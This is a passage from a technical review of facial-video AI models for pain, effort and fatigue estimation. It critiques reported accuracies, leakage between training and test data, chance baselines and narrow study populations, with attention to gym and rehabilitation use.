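Video models add timing, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, an older network that followed the face through time reached an AUROC of 0.93 on UNBC-McMaster, but two later video transformers reached only 0.86 and 0.87, about the same as ViTPain managed from still images. (The tests divided the patients differently, so the gap of 0.06 may owe something to that.)

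ReFace, the transformer described earlier, takes every tenth frame of a ten-second clip and cuts the face into quarters before processing it. Gkikas and colleagues hoped the split would help the network treat the brow, eyes and mouth as separate sources of information.

**Synthetic faces** address the shortage of severe pain in real data, since researchers can't ethically cause people more pain to collect it. To build a dataset called 3DPain, Lin and colleagues generated neutral three-dimensional heads, used an image generator to give them realistic skin, moved the faces according to chosen action units, and rendered them from several angles. Because they chose the action units, they knew every image's PSPI exactly. The dataset has 82,500 images of 2,500 synthetic people. Of these people, 1,723 are men, 777 are women, and only 82 are Black, although Lin and colleagues call the set balanced.

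Researchers trained networks on synthetic faces first and then on UNBC-McMaster. The hardest test was finding frames with a PSPI of 3 or more, which make up 6% of the archive. Flagging every frame would give an F1 of 0.12. An ordinary vision transformer, which needs a lot of training data, scored 0.20 without the synthetic faces and 0.40 with them, but a 2021 network that already compared each face with a neutral picture improved only from 0.45 to 0.47. ViTPain scored 0.43, but this varied by 0.17 between groups of test patients, which is a lot for groups of about five people.

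In *ReMiX-MAE*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on real faces without pain labels by hiding patches of normal, thermal and depth video and training it to fill them in. The finished system needs only normal video, which suits clinics because they rarely have thermal or depth cameras.

### Why the headline figures differ so much

*Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)* (Cascella, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of adults and found accuracies from about 70% to over 90%. The studies often had small datasets and no test on outside data. *Application of AI in Multilevel Pain Assessment Using Facial Images* (Huo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies that graded pain into several levels. Accuracy ranged from 27% to 99%, and only three studies tested on outside data. Only one of the 45 used the EmoPain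 dataset. Its model estimated pain on 11 levels, and the estimates had a concordance of 0.174 with the labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

Some of that spread comes from the number of classes. In Cascella and colleagues' table, one 2025 system that combines face and voice scored up to 99.5% with three classes and 87.4% with five. Guessing among equally sized classes would score 33% and 20%. The table lists 79.9% on BioVid for a 2024 video transformer but omits the number of classes, so readers can't tell how good the result is. It would be outstanding on all five levels but much more ordinary on two, where guessing would score 50%.

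The lowest accuracy in Huo and colleagues' range, 27%, came from a 2018 model on BioVid's five pain levels and was only seven points above chance. The highest, 99%, came from a 2022 model that sorted UNBC-McMaster frames into four levels, where labelling every frame "no pain" may already score 83%. That model used a single split of the archive into training and test data. Neighbouring frames of one person are almost identical, so if a split puts one patient's frames on both sides, a network can score well by recognising the patient. A 2019 model that also used four levels, but was tested only on patients excluded from its training data, scored 75%. That is worse than labelling every frame "no pain", unless its developers had first removed many of the painless frames, as many do.

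Huo and colleagues pooled six studies and estimated both sensitivity and specificity at 98%. I would not quote that figure. The pool could include only studies that published full counts of hits and misses, and none of the studies listed with such counts tested its model by holding out one person at a time. Huo and colleagues also judged all 45 studies to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

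A simple correction makes accuracies easier to compare:

gain = (accuracy − score for always giving the commonest answer) / (100% − that score)

It reads like R², with 0 for a model no better than its laziest rival.

| Model and test | Classes | Equal guessing | Commonest answer | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Pain organisers' 2024 baseline, video | 3 | 33% | 48% | 40.1% | −15% |
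| ReFace (2026), AI4Pain | 3 | 33% | 48% | 56.00% | 15% |
| ReMiX-MAE (2026), chronic pain patients | 3 | 33% | 43.8% | 39.8% | −7% |
| The same | 4 | 25% | 35.9% | 31.9% | −6% |
| The same | 5 | 20% | 25.0% | 25.5% | under 1% |

The organisers' baseline was a support vector machine that took facial measurements as input. Transformers have since replaced it, and ReFace has the highest published score among the systems that Gkikas and colleagues compare, some of which also use a sensor for blood flow in the brain.

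The test scores that Gkikas and colleagues report for their own system all fit a set of 300 clips, which would be 25 from each of 12 people. On that reading, ReFace's 56% is 168 correct answers, compared with 165 for the next best model that used only video and 144 (48%) for always answering "high". If the clips were independent, the margin of error on 56% would be between five and six points either way, putting the lower end just above 48%. The real margin is wider because each person supplied 25 clips. The same configuration scored 45.00% on the 12 validation volunteers, and the 11-point gap suggests that such scores depend heavily on who is in the sample. Gkikas and colleagues acknowledge that both groups are small.

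One side result puzzles me more. A version that saw only the bottom-left quarter of the face scored 55.67%, classifying just one fewer clip correctly than the full system. That quarter should contain part of the nose and mouth but no brows or eyes, which supply 11 of PSPI's 16 points. The mouth may reveal more about pain than PSPI scores reflect, as the research on mouth opening suggests. Or the network may be relying on something in these recordings other than pain expressions. A buyer would want to know which before using it on someone who is out of breath.

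### Tests on patients

The largest recent hospital test with a clear result is *Application of deep learning-based facial pain recognition model for postoperative pain assessment* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues. They adjusted a single-image network on 3,411 photographs of 503 patients after surgery. The network was best at identifying severe pain, with an AUROC of 0.898, where 0.5 is chance. When they mixed in photographs of 51 volunteers simulating pain, the AUROC was 0.867. Severe pain is the easiest level to see, so the result supports using the software as an alarm for severe pain more than as a pain score. Because there are about seven photographs per patient, anyone considering the software should ask whether the same patients appeared in both training and testing.

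Cascella and colleagues list two more surgical studies from 2025. One, on 200 patients, reports about 0.92 for accuracy, sensitivity and F1, but the review's table doesn't give the number of classes, so chance accuracy could be 50% or much lower. The other covered several hospitals and included the kind of test on outside data that the field lacks, but the review describes its result only as a "strong AUROC".

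Bi and colleagues' 2026 results are much less encouraging, but I trust them more because the researchers tested each patient with a model that had never seen that patient and used the patient's own rating as the label. They used an iPhone to film 36 people with chronic pain at a clinic before and after injections. Their accuracies in the table above are averages over patients. Across all videos, the five-class model got 19 of 64 right, while always choosing the most common answer would have got 16. With three classes, a plain classifier using action units and PSPI got 30 right, the new network got 29, and always choosing the most common answer would have got 28.

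Even these numbers are slightly too favorable. Bi and colleagues began with 72 videos and dropped the eight in which PSPI and the patient's rating disagreed most. A face-reading model would be most likely to misjudge those patients, and a clinic can't drop them. Across all 72 videos, average PSPI had a correlation of −0.07 with the ratings, so it was useless for estimating how much pain these patients reported. Many patients looked nearly neutral while reporting a lot of pain.

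Bi and colleagues also got a hopeful result in testing whether the model's estimates fell when a patient's pain dropped by three points or more after treatment. The model was right 66.7% of the time, against 50.0% for an older network, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. They reasonably call this a feasibility study, but tracking change in one person is closer to what a coach or physiotherapist needs than sorting different people into five pain categories.

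PainChek, a phone app for people who can't report pain, doesn't rely on the face alone. Software checks a short video for nine facial movements, and a carer answers yes-or-no questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body, for 42 items in all. In an early validation in Australian care homes, its developers found a correlation of about 0.88 with the Abbey Pain Scale, which staff fill in by watching the resident. That correlation is for the software and carer's combined score, and the Abbey scale also includes facial expression. The result shows that the app can stand in for a paper checklist, but not how well the face software works by itself.

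PainChek went on sale as a medical device in Australia and Europe in 2017. Device authorisations apply to a particular country, version and group of patients, so an authorisation for dementia care would not cover use in a gym. A buyer should check the national regulator's register for the current entry.

### Picking one

For an alarm that flags severe pain after surgery, a single-image network is the choice best supported by patient evidence so far, provided the vendor can show a test on patients from another hospital. For grading pain on a scale, recent tests on people outside the training data give little reason to buy a model yet. For exercise, I would start with a model that reports each facial action unit separately and compares it with the user's own resting face. It will probably not be more accurate, but a physiotherapist can see why it made a mistake.

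For any pain model, the most useful document a vendor can supply is a table comparing true pain levels with predicted ones, with the number of people in each row. Buyers can use it to work out the score from always predicting the most common level, the sensitivity for each level, and whether the model ever predicts "high". If a vendor offers only a percentage, buyers should ask for the table before discussing price.

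## Estimating effort and fatigue during exercise

Pain researchers can compare their models on shared datasets, but teams that study effort have mostly recorded their own volunteers, often a few dozen students on exercise bikes. Few have built a model that outputs an effort score, as Kreis and colleagues did for the sit-to-stand test. Most have looked for facial movements that increase as the work gets harder. Such results can show that a face contains information about effort, but not how accurately a product would estimate it.

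### Cycling to exhaustion

In the usual experiment, a volunteer pedals against a resistance that rises every two or three minutes, rating the effort at each step, until they can't go on. Sinika Timme and Ralf Brand tested 132 sport students this way for *Affect and exertion during incremental physical exercise*, starting at 25 watts and adding 25 watts every two minutes. They used Affdex, a commercial program, to detect 20 facial movements in webcam video, and calculated the share of each step during which each movement was visible. Riders rated their effort on Borg's 6-to-20 scale and how good or bad they felt from −5 to +5.

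An open mouth correlated most strongly with effort ratings, at 0.70 in the 113 riders with usable recordings. A dropped jaw, which is a wider opening, came next at 0.51, and no other movement exceeded 0.32. Riders' mouths tended to be open more of the time as the ride got harder, and this accounted for about half of the variation in each rider's ratings (0.70² = 0.49). Because the correlations compare each rider only with the same rider at other steps, they don't show whether two riders whose mouths are open equally often are working equally hard.

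Timme and Brand tested whether the link between mouth opening and effort was steeper in some riders than in others. Allowing for such differences did not improve their statistical model (p = 0.99). If this holds for other people, a coaching app might only need to learn how open a user's mouth normally is.

Heart rate correlated with effort more strongly than any facial movement did, at 0.82 among the 54 riders who wore a heart sensor. But the experiment's gradual ramp suits heart rate, which has two minutes to catch up at each step. Facial movements may add more information during a 30-second set of squats, when heart rate has less time to respond, even if the camera can also estimate the pulse from the skin.

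A 2025 study, *Facial Lower-Region Changes During High-Intensity Exercise as Predictors of Reduced Arousal State*, used different, open-source software (Py-Feat) on 25 male students and also found the signs of effort around the mouth. Parted lips (AU25), a dropped jaw (AU26), a raised upper lip (AU10) and a raised chin (AU17) correlated with load, heart rate, blood lactate and perceived exertion, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.63. The agreement on lips and jaw is good evidence that those movements do track effort. The raised chin is more doubtful, since its correlation with effort in Timme and Brand's much larger group was 0.03.

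Neither of those experiments tested whether a rider makes the same facial movements on another occasion. *Facial feature tracking* (2018) had 15 cyclists ride to exhaustion three times and measured how far points on their faces moved. The reliability of this measure was 0.65 to 0.68, so roughly a third of the variation in scores came from inconsistency between trials. Facial movement explained 38% to 45% of the variation in perceived exertion and 24% to 31% of the variation in power output.

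Whole-face movement also varied widely between cyclists, with a mean of 3,464 mm and a standard deviation of 3,364 mm, so a fixed threshold in millimetres would not work. The upper face moved more than the lower face at every intensity. This can be consistent with the findings about the mouth, because a part of the face can move a lot without moving in step with effort.

In all of these rides, resistance, elapsed time, body heat and tiredness rise together, so anything that increases during the ride will correlate with effort, whether or not it reflects effort. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *Frowning and Jaw Clenching Muscle Activity Reflects the Perception of Effort*, defend the design by citing research in which riders gave similar ratings when the steps came in random order. That is reassuring about the ratings, but it doesn't show whether an open mouth would close again when an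 easy step followed a hard one, which matters for a coaching app.

### Lifting and gripping

Effort and fatigue are harder to estimate from video during lifting, because the head often moves and a set may last only seconds. In *Identification of muscle fatigue by tracking facial expressions*, Uchida, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) chose arm curls because the head stays still. Eleven trained men curled a barbell until they could not complete another repetition, once with 50% of the most they could lift and once with 85%.

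Five examiners, who had practised for about 50 hours, scored AU12, which pulls the corners of the lips up as in a smile, from 0 to 5. The average score rose from 1.1 on the first repetition to 4.6 on the last with the lighter bar, and from 1.5 to 4.4 with the heavier bar. Uchida and colleagues report these as increases of about 76% and 66%, but they divided each increase by the final score. Measured from the starting score, as most readers would assume, the increases are 318% and 193%.

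The final AU12 scores for the two loads did not differ significantly, although the men managed about 13 repetitions with the lighter bar and 7 with the heavier one. AU12 therefore seems to reflect how close a lifter is to failure more than the weight on the bar. That would be useful to a coach, but the researchers analysed only the first and last repetitions, so their data cannot show whether AU12 rises steadily through a set or jumps on the final repetition. An app designed to stop a lifter two repetitions before failure would need a steady rise. The researchers also collected no effort ratings, so the study links facial movement to muscle failure but not to how hard the set felt.

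Some of the men appeared to smile at maximum effort, and Uchida and colleagues describe this smile as artificial or forced. Timme and Brand's cyclists also "smiled" more often as they worked harder and felt worse. An emotion-recognition product might well mistake these expressions for enjoyment.

*Facial Video based Detection of Physical Fatigue for Maximal Muscle Activity* (Haque, Irani and colleagues, 2016) is unusual in comparing video with a measured loss of strength, which is what fatigue means. Sixteen people squeezed a handgrip as hard as they could for 30 to 180 seconds, and the grip meter recorded when their force fell. The software detects the shaking of tiring muscles, which reaches the head, and does not use facial expressions.

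It tracks points on the face, averages their movement, keeps only the shaking that repeats three to five times a second, and measures the energy E of that shaking in each short block of video. It then compares E with the average energy before fatigue began, E₀:

fatigue index = 10 × (E/E₀) × tanh(0.01 × (E/E₀ − 1))

For small inputs, tanh is almost equal to its input, so the index is 0 when the shaking is at its normal level and rises increasingly fast as the shaking grows. The software reports fatigue when the index passes 1. If that threshold applies to the formula as written, this happens when the shaking has about 3.7 times its normal energy.

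For each video, Haque and colleagues added the error in the detected start of fatigue to the error in its detected end. This total averaged 4.59 seconds in 54 laboratory videos and 2.65 seconds in 11 videos from a commercial fitness centre. They write that performance was better in the laboratory, but by these figures the error was smaller in the fitness centre. In 12 videos with stretches of dark, blurred or turned faces, discarding those faces reduced the average error from 65.32 seconds to 3.79 seconds.

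The method only suits all-out effort by someone who is otherwise fairly still. Haque and colleagues left out moderate exercise because they had no reliable measure of fatigue for it. The method would work even less well for running, because a runner takes nearly three steps a second and the head bounces with each one, at the edge of the frequency range the software analyzes.

### Why hard work changes the face

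People grimace during hard exercise partly because the brain areas that control the face, arms and legs overlap and connect, so a strong command to the legs can also activate muscles in the face. Huang and colleagues call this motor overflow. They also describe a theory that the brain sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory areas, and that this copy produces the feeling of effort. If so, the grimace and the feeling come from the same command, which is a good reason to expect the grimace to reveal something about how much effort a person feels.

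Motor overflow occurs mainly under strain, so it would cause little facial muscle activity during easy work. Huang and colleagues found this pattern when they recorded electrical activity in the facial muscles of 33 cyclists. Heart rate, effort ratings and thigh muscle activity rose at every step of the ride, but facial muscle activity rose significantly only at high power. It would probably be hard to tell an effort of 2 from an effort of 4 on video.

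Frowning is the expression people most associate with effort, and earlier work by Helma de Morree and Samuele Marcora had linked it to effort in leg extensions and steady cycling. In Huang and colleagues' ramp test, activity in the frowning muscle correlated only weakly with effort ratings, at 0.27 in men and 0.19 in women, and the correlation in women was not statistically significant. Activity in the jaw-clenching muscle correlated much more strongly, at 0.72 in men and 0.85 in women.

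Timme and Brand's riders dropped their jaws as they worked harder, but Huang and colleagues' riders clenched theirs. Riders may do both, clenching as they push and opening their mouths as they breathe. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their electrodes may have picked up signals from other muscles, such as those in the neck. The clenching result is of limited use for video analysis, since a jaw can tighten behind closed lips with little visible movement.

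Clenching the teeth may also help a lifter produce force, since Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people produced more leg force while doing it. A trained lifter who has learned to brace this way might clench on every heavy repetition, including the comfortable ones.

Breathing probably explains most of the mouth opening. Air flows faster through the mouth than through the nose, and Timme and Brand think the body's need for more air is the most likely cause of their main result. They suggest that the mouth may open at the ventilatory threshold, the intensity at which breathing starts to increase out of proportion to the work, and that the jaw may drop above it. They didn't measure breathing, so this is a guess. If they are right, an open mouth will be a poor sign of effort when someone has a blocked nose or is chatting between sets. It may also be a poor sign during heavy lifting,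 because many lifters hold their breath.

Electrodes avoid some of the camera's problems, but the newest recordings are preliminary. In *Facial electromyography during exercise using soft electrode array* (2024), Ibrahim, Ketko and colleagues stuck 16 soft electrodes to the faces of five women and one man, who then cycled to exhaustion. The published summary gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between facial and thigh muscle activity, but only nine of the 16 electrodes reached that level, and the one over the main smiling muscle had a correlation of −0.02. These figures also come from smiles that the riders made on request at the end of each step. The team showed that the electrodes stay on and keep working on a sweating face, which was their aim, but not that a rider's natural expression follows effort this closely.

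Exercise also heats the face. For *Estimating Exercise-Induced Fatigue from Thermal Facial Images* (2023), Lage Cañellas, Álvarez Casado and colleagues filmed 80 people with a thermal camera, once at rest and once during the roughly five minutes after intense exercise. They trained neural networks on more than 400,000 single frames to estimate fatigue from 0 to 100. The best network had an average error of 13.66 points, with a standard deviation between users of 14.43.

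This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers did not measure fatigue. They labelled every resting frame 0 and gave the frames after exercise labels that fell from 100 to 0 as time passed. A program that could tell only whether someone had just exercised, and answered 0 if not and 50 if so, would make no error on the resting videos and an average error of 25 on the others, or 12.5 overall. That is lower than the network's overall error, even though the program would not grade fatigue. On the frames after exercise, the network's average error was 22.20.

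Lage Cañellas and colleagues acknowledge that the countdown was somewhat arbitrary and that people recover at different speeds. Ordinary face detectors work badly on thermal images, so the researchers cropped the middle of the picture, and volunteers had to keep still about a metre from the camera. Heat may prove a useful signal, but researchers need to test it during exercise and against effort ratings or lost strength.

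### When effort looks like pain

Uchida and colleagues list the facial changes that occur in acute pain, and besides most of the PSPI movements they include pulled lip corners (AU12) and an open mouth. All of these also occur in hard exercise. PSPI has some protection, because it ignores the mouth opening and the pulled lip corners. But all six of the movements it does include became more common as Timme and Brand's cyclists worked harder:

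| Movement | Closest action unit | Counts towards PSPI? | Correlation with effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | AU25 | No | 0.70 |
| Jaw dropped | AU26 | No | 0.51 |
| Eyes closed | AU43 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Nose wrinkled | AU9 | Yes | 0.29 |
| Upper lip raised | AU10 | Yes | 0.27 |
| Eyelids tightened | AU7 | Yes | 0.26 |
| Smile | AU6 with AU12 | AU6 only | 0.25 |
| Cheeks raised | AU6 | Yes | 0.21 |
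| Brows furrowed | AU4 | Yes | 0.17 |

The six correlations are small, but PSPI adds the movements together, so the total would tend to rise during a hard ride. A lifter who screws up his face on the last repetition can score 9 out of 16 whether or not anything hurts. The pain datasets used to train models contain few if any faces like his labelled "no pain". SherpaAI could easily mistake his effort for pain.

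Cycling to exhaustion is often painful, and Timme and Brand did not ask their riders about pain, so it is hard to say how much of the rise is a false alarm. Real thigh pain may have caused some of the nose wrinkling.

Their data suggest a way to separate the two. After allowing for effort, nose wrinkling was the best facial sign of how bad the riders felt, explaining 15.5% of the variation within riders. Effort did not significantly predict nose wrinkling after allowing for how the riders felt. They note that pain researchers also associate this movement with the unpleasantness of pain. A model might therefore use the mouth to estimate effort and the nose to estimate distress. It would still confuse pain with other kinds of distress, and the link between nose wrinkling and feeling varied significantly between riders, unlike the link between the mouth and effort.

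No exercise study described here compares the same people working equally hard with and without pain, which is the comparison needed to show whether a model can tell pain from effort. A developer can easily get a rough answer by asking users to rate their pain and effort after each set. Among sets rated 8 or more for effort and 0 for pain, the share that the pain model leaves unflagged is its specificity for hard, painless work. Without this figure, a vendor doesn't know how often the product mistakes hard exercise for pain.

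### People with chronic pain who exercise

The EmoPain dataset, which has both back pain patients and healthy people, comes closest to that experiment. In *The Automatic Detection of Chronic Pain-Related Expression*, Aung, Kaltwang and colleagues had eight untrained observers continuously rate the pain in participants' faces and four experts mark protective behaviour, such as guarding or stiffness. The healthy participants show movement without chronic pain, but the exercises involved little strain. Even in the harder version, participants held only a 2 kg weight in each hand while bending and reaching.

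Pain is rare even in these recordings. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* reports a pained face in 11.4% of frames and protective behaviour in 8.6%. *EMOPAIN Challenge 2020* trained simple neural networks on facial measurements from 19 people and tested them on eight others, three of whom had back pain. The combined model's average error was only 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 10, but its predictions were weakly related to the observers' ratings, with a correlation of 0.10 and a concordance of 0.06.

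The error is small because the label is usually 0. The organisers published how many frames had each label for the nine people they used to tune their models. From those counts, a program that always answered 0 would have had an average error of 0.73, compared with 1.26 for the combined model. The organisers' models were deliberately basic and date from 2020, and the organisers say the task was difficult for simple networks. But the EmoPain model mentioned earlier, with a concordance of 0.174, was not much more useful.

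Adding body cues may help distinguish pain from effort. *Automated Pain Detection from Facial Expressions using FACS* (2018) summarises an analysis in which 70% of pained faces in the EmoPain dataset occurred with protective behaviour. A grimace from someone who is also guarding their back is therefore better evidence of pain than a grimace alone. The cue is less clear in a weights room, where people tense their trunks on purpose. Bracing is one of five pain behaviours on a widely used checklist for back pain, but coaches also teach it.

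Body-based models have also had trouble with new people. In an earlier study, the challenge organisers sorted EmoPain participants into healthy, low pain and high pain with an F1 of 0.90, using a separate model for each type of movement. For the challenge, they built one model for all movements to make the most of limited data. Its accuracy on new people was 35%, compared with 33% for guessing. The two tests differ in several ways, but a developer with enough data should probably try one model per exercise before a general one.

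Aung and colleagues cite research in which visible pain behaviour correlated highly with people's emotional state but was a poor guide to the pain they reported. Many people with chronic pain avoid movement because they fear it will hurt them. In rehabilitation, a patient who stiffens and grimaces before bending may be more frightened than in pain. Physiotherapists often respond to this fear by reassuring the patient, giving a breathing prompt, or breaking the movement into smaller parts.

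### Who the studies leave out

The exercise studies cover a narrow slice of the people who exercise:

| Study | People | What they were doing on camera or with sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Timme and Brand | 113 sport students aged 18 to 36 | Cycling in an evenly lit laboratory |
| *Facial Lower-Region Changes* | 25 male students | Cycling |
| *Facial feature tracking* | 15 cyclists | Cycling |
| Huang and colleagues | 33 students, average age 22 | Cycling, with electrodes |
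| Ibrahim and colleagues | 6 active adults, average age 26 | Cycling, with electrodes |
| Uchida and colleagues | 11 trained men, average age 23 | Arm curls |
| Haque and colleagues | 16 people aged 25 to 40 | Squeezing a handgrip |
| Lage Cañellas and colleagues | 80 people aged 18 to 68 | Keeping still, before and after exercise |

Only the thermal study is known to include anyone over 40, and it did not film people during exercise. The summary of *Facial feature tracking* does not give the cyclists' ages. No team set out to study people with heart or lung disease, who may have the most to gain because many take beta blockers, drugs that hold the heart rate down and make it a poor guide to effort. Untrained people are nearly as scarce, since most volunteers already exercised regularly. Timme and Brand's volunteers averaged 337 minutes of at least moderate activity a week.

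Recording conditions were also favourable. Timme and Brand excluded anyone who had a beard or depended on glasses. They still lost six riders, even with the camera close to the face, because the software failed to find the face more than 10% of the time. They lost seven more because of disturbances such as people walking in or loud music from the gym next door, which are normal in a working gym. Haque and colleagues' 11 clips are the only ones from a commercial fitness centre, and they show people squeezing a handgrip.

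None of these experiments took place outdoors, where people squint in sunlight. Squinting tightens the eyelids and raises the cheeks, and either movement adds to a PSPI score.

Recent projects have not widened the range much. In a study listed on Syfrah, a website that reproduces clinical trial records, researchers film the faces of healthy people aged 18 to 35 during 30-second breaks between cycling steps. Faces filmed during breaks show the start of recovery, which may look quite different from strain. Other research on effort also covers strength training less than cycling and running. According to *Estimation of Resistance Training RPE* (2025), most attempts to estimate perceived exertion with machine learning have used cardiovascular exercise.

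Some developers now film the body instead of the face. *Put Your Muscle Into It* (2026) presents XEM², which estimates the work of individual muscle groups by applying a standard mathematical model of muscle to camera footage. Its developers checked the measurements with ten people doing five stationary exercises, and found that the system also gave reliable information about how hard participants felt each muscle group had worked. The output would show a lifter that the left leg was doing more work than the right, which a strained face could not reveal.

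## Testing on new people and in new settings

Kreis and colleagues' effort model reached an R² of 0.95, which is almost perfect, when its training data included other video frames of the people in the test. For people who were not in the training data, R² was −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average rating for everyone. A coaching app's new users won't be in the training data, so a buyer needs the result for new people.

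### One model, two results

The 60 participants were healthy adults aged 18 to 30 who weighed between 50 and 75 kg. They did the two-minute sit-to-stand test with their hands on their shoulders and their eyes forward.

Each frame's label came from a straight line through that person's CR10 ratings, which were taken every 30 seconds. For ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the label would rise by 2 points every 30 seconds, or about 0.003 points per frame.

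OpenFace estimated the strength of 17 action units in each frame, and the researchers averaged each unit's strength over 49 frames, or about two seconds. Their best model was a decision tree that reached its answer through a chain of up to 28 yes-or-no questions about its inputs.

| Training data | R² | Mean error in Borg points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of all frames, chosen at random | 0.95 | 0.12 |
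| 50% of all frames, chosen at random | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 25% of all frames, chosen at random | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| All frames of 80% of the people | −0.28 | 2.3 |

The paper's text gives the error for shuffled frames as about one Borg point, but its tables give 0.12. The tables must be right, because the mean absolute error can't exceed the root mean squared error, which is about half a point here.

The published mean squared error of 0.08 and R² of −0.28 imply that the labels had a variance of about 0.08 / 1.28 = 0.0625, and so a standard deviation of 0.25, or 2.5 Borg points. A program that always guessed the average would therefore have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.5 points, compared with the model's 2.8.

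Kreis and colleagues state that the model does not work for people outside the training data. But they open their conclusion with an accuracy above 97% for sorting frames into "exhausted" and "not exhausted", and they published no result on new people for that task.

### How the answer leaks into the test

Leakage means that the training data gives the model information about the test answers that it would not have in real use. Shuffling video frames before splitting them into training and test sets can easily cause it. With 80% of frames in training, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also test frames is 0.2 × 0.2, so 96% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. After smoothing, neighbouring frames share 48 of the 49 values in their averages, and their labels are almost the same. The decision tree can therefore find the matching moment in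 the recording and repeat its label without learning anything about what effort looks like.

Training on only 25% of frames doesn't solve the problem, since it still leaves about six training frames in every second of video. The good result in that test shows at most that the model can fill gaps between training frames from the same recording, so it doesn't establish Kreis and colleagues' conclusion that the model works well for people in its training data.

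Their smoothing results fit this explanation. R² was 0.23 without smoothing, 0.87 with a 25-frame average, 0.95 with 49 frames and 0.98 with a filter that used the whole recording. Some of the gain may be real, because smoothing also removes noise. In *Pain Detection in Masked Faces during Procedural Sedation*, Zarghami, Mafeld and colleagues (2022) tested each of 14 hospital patients with a model trained on the others. Averaging over the last second raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.82. Kreis and colleagues didn't repeat their smoothing comparison on new people, so we don't know how much of their gain would remain.

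The straight-line labels cause a separate problem because, within each recording, they depend only on time. A model could predict them from anything that drifts over two minutes, such as OpenFace's estimate of the person's neutral face, which the software keeps adjusting as the video runs. Testing on new people does not fix this, because effort rises over time for nearly everyone in a test like this one. A developer can check for the problem by filming sessions in which hard and easy sets alternate, and by scoring the model only at the moments when people gave a rating.

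Before training, the researchers watched the videos and scored how easy it was to see each person's exhaustion, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (looks very exhausted). The main results leave out anyone who smiled and anyone scored below 3, including people who did not look exhausted. Including everyone lowered R² only from 0.95 to 0.91, but this doesn't show that the selection was harmless, because the comparison used shuffled frames, and even an inexpressive face is easy to match with neighbouring frames from the same video. The −0.28 also comes from the selected group, so the result for ordinary users could be worse.

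Pain researchers make similar selections. In *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection*, Prajod, Huber and André left out 20 of the 87 people in BioVid because their faces did not visibly react to the heat. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) describes discarding the first two seconds of each clip of the strongest pain, when faces usually have not yet responded. For its two-class pain task, *OpenAHBU* keeps only the painless clips and those of the strongest heat, 6,920 of 17,300 in total. These choices can help a model learn, but in test data they remove cases that a product will meet, such as gym users with mild pain or still faces.

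Leakage can also occur when a model is tested on people held out of training. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, filmed 61 intensive-care patients and ran five rounds of training on 49 of them and testing on the other 12. They chose six action units by averaging importance scores over all five rounds, then tested those six in the same rounds. Every patient was in the training data for most of the rounds, so the test patients helped determine which units were chosen. Accuracy at telling severe pain from none was 84.7% with the chosen units and 81.3% with the PSPI units, a gap small enough that the leak could explain it.

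The rest of their result is more solid and suggests what to expect from new people filmed in the same place. Always answering "no pain" would have been right about 56% of the time, so 84.7% is a real gain. For mild pain, the best model with the chosen units reached 70.6%, compared with 57% for always answering "no pain". On BioVid, a 2022 model tested on one held-out person at a time distinguished no pain from the strongest heat with 73.2% accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. This was state of the art at the time, according to *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*.

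### Retraining on each user

Kreis and colleagues' model did poorly on new people, so they propose retraining it on examples from each user. They describe the right test for this but did not run it. The test is to train on everyone but one person, retrain on some of that person's data and see whether the estimates improve.

Retraining the model requires video of the user at easy, moderate and hard effort, with ratings for each. A two-minute session with one rating every 30 seconds gives four ratings, so the user would probably need several sessions, and perhaps several for each exercise, to provide enough data. The operator would also need permission to use the video for training.

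Retraining does not help in the first session, because the user still gets the general model. That model did worse than a constant guess, and the user may decide from that session whether to trust the app.

The 0.95 is weak evidence that retraining would work later, because the training and test frames came from the same two minutes, with the same camera position, light and state of mind. A fair test would train the model on one session and test it on another from a later day. Facial movement had a reliability of only 0.65 to 0.68 in the cyclists who rode to exhaustion three times, which suggests that some of what a model learns in one session will not carry over to the next.

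Results from pain research are not very encouraging. *Evaluating the Effectiveness, Generalizability, and Explainability of Video Swin Transformers* (Rau, 2024) compares two models from the same earlier study. On the shoulder-pain recordings, the personalised model had an F1 score of 0.47 and the other had 0.46. Both scores varied by about 0.2 between tests, so the 0.01 difference is too small to show that either model is better.

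Recording a resting face is an easier form of calibration, and it can help in the first session because it needs no ratings. Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, included an individual baseline in a system for 50 patients recovering from surgery.

Zarghami and colleagues' results suggest why a personal baseline might help. When they added shoulder-pain recordings to the training data, the AUROC for all patients' frames pooled together fell from 0.82 to 0.70, but the average within-patient AUROC, for the 12 patients who showed any pain, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. The within-patient AUROC measures how well the model scores a patient's painful moments above that patient's painless ones, while the pooled AUROC also compares moments from different patients. So the model probably ranked moments well within most patients but gave some patients higher scores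 throughout. Each patient was also scored by a separately trained model, which may explain part of the difference. A threshold set for each person could recover some of the lost performance.

Repeating the user's last rating is a simple alternative to a calibrated app. If a lifter rated the previous set a 6, then 6 is a sensible guess for the next set at the same weight. Retraining is worthwhile only if the camera's estimate is closer to the lifter's next rating than this guess is.

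### Moving to a different setting

A model can pass a test on new people and still fail in a new setting, because, as *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* notes, most developers test on the dataset they trained on. In each comparison below, researchers tested two models on the same new people, one trained on similar recordings and the other on recordings from elsewhere.

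| Tested on | Measure | Trained on similar recordings | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 heat-pain volunteers | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 70% | 59% (shoulder pain) |
| 4 shoulder-pain patients | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 80% | 71% (heat pain) |
| 14 masked, sedated patients | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.64 (shoulder pain) |
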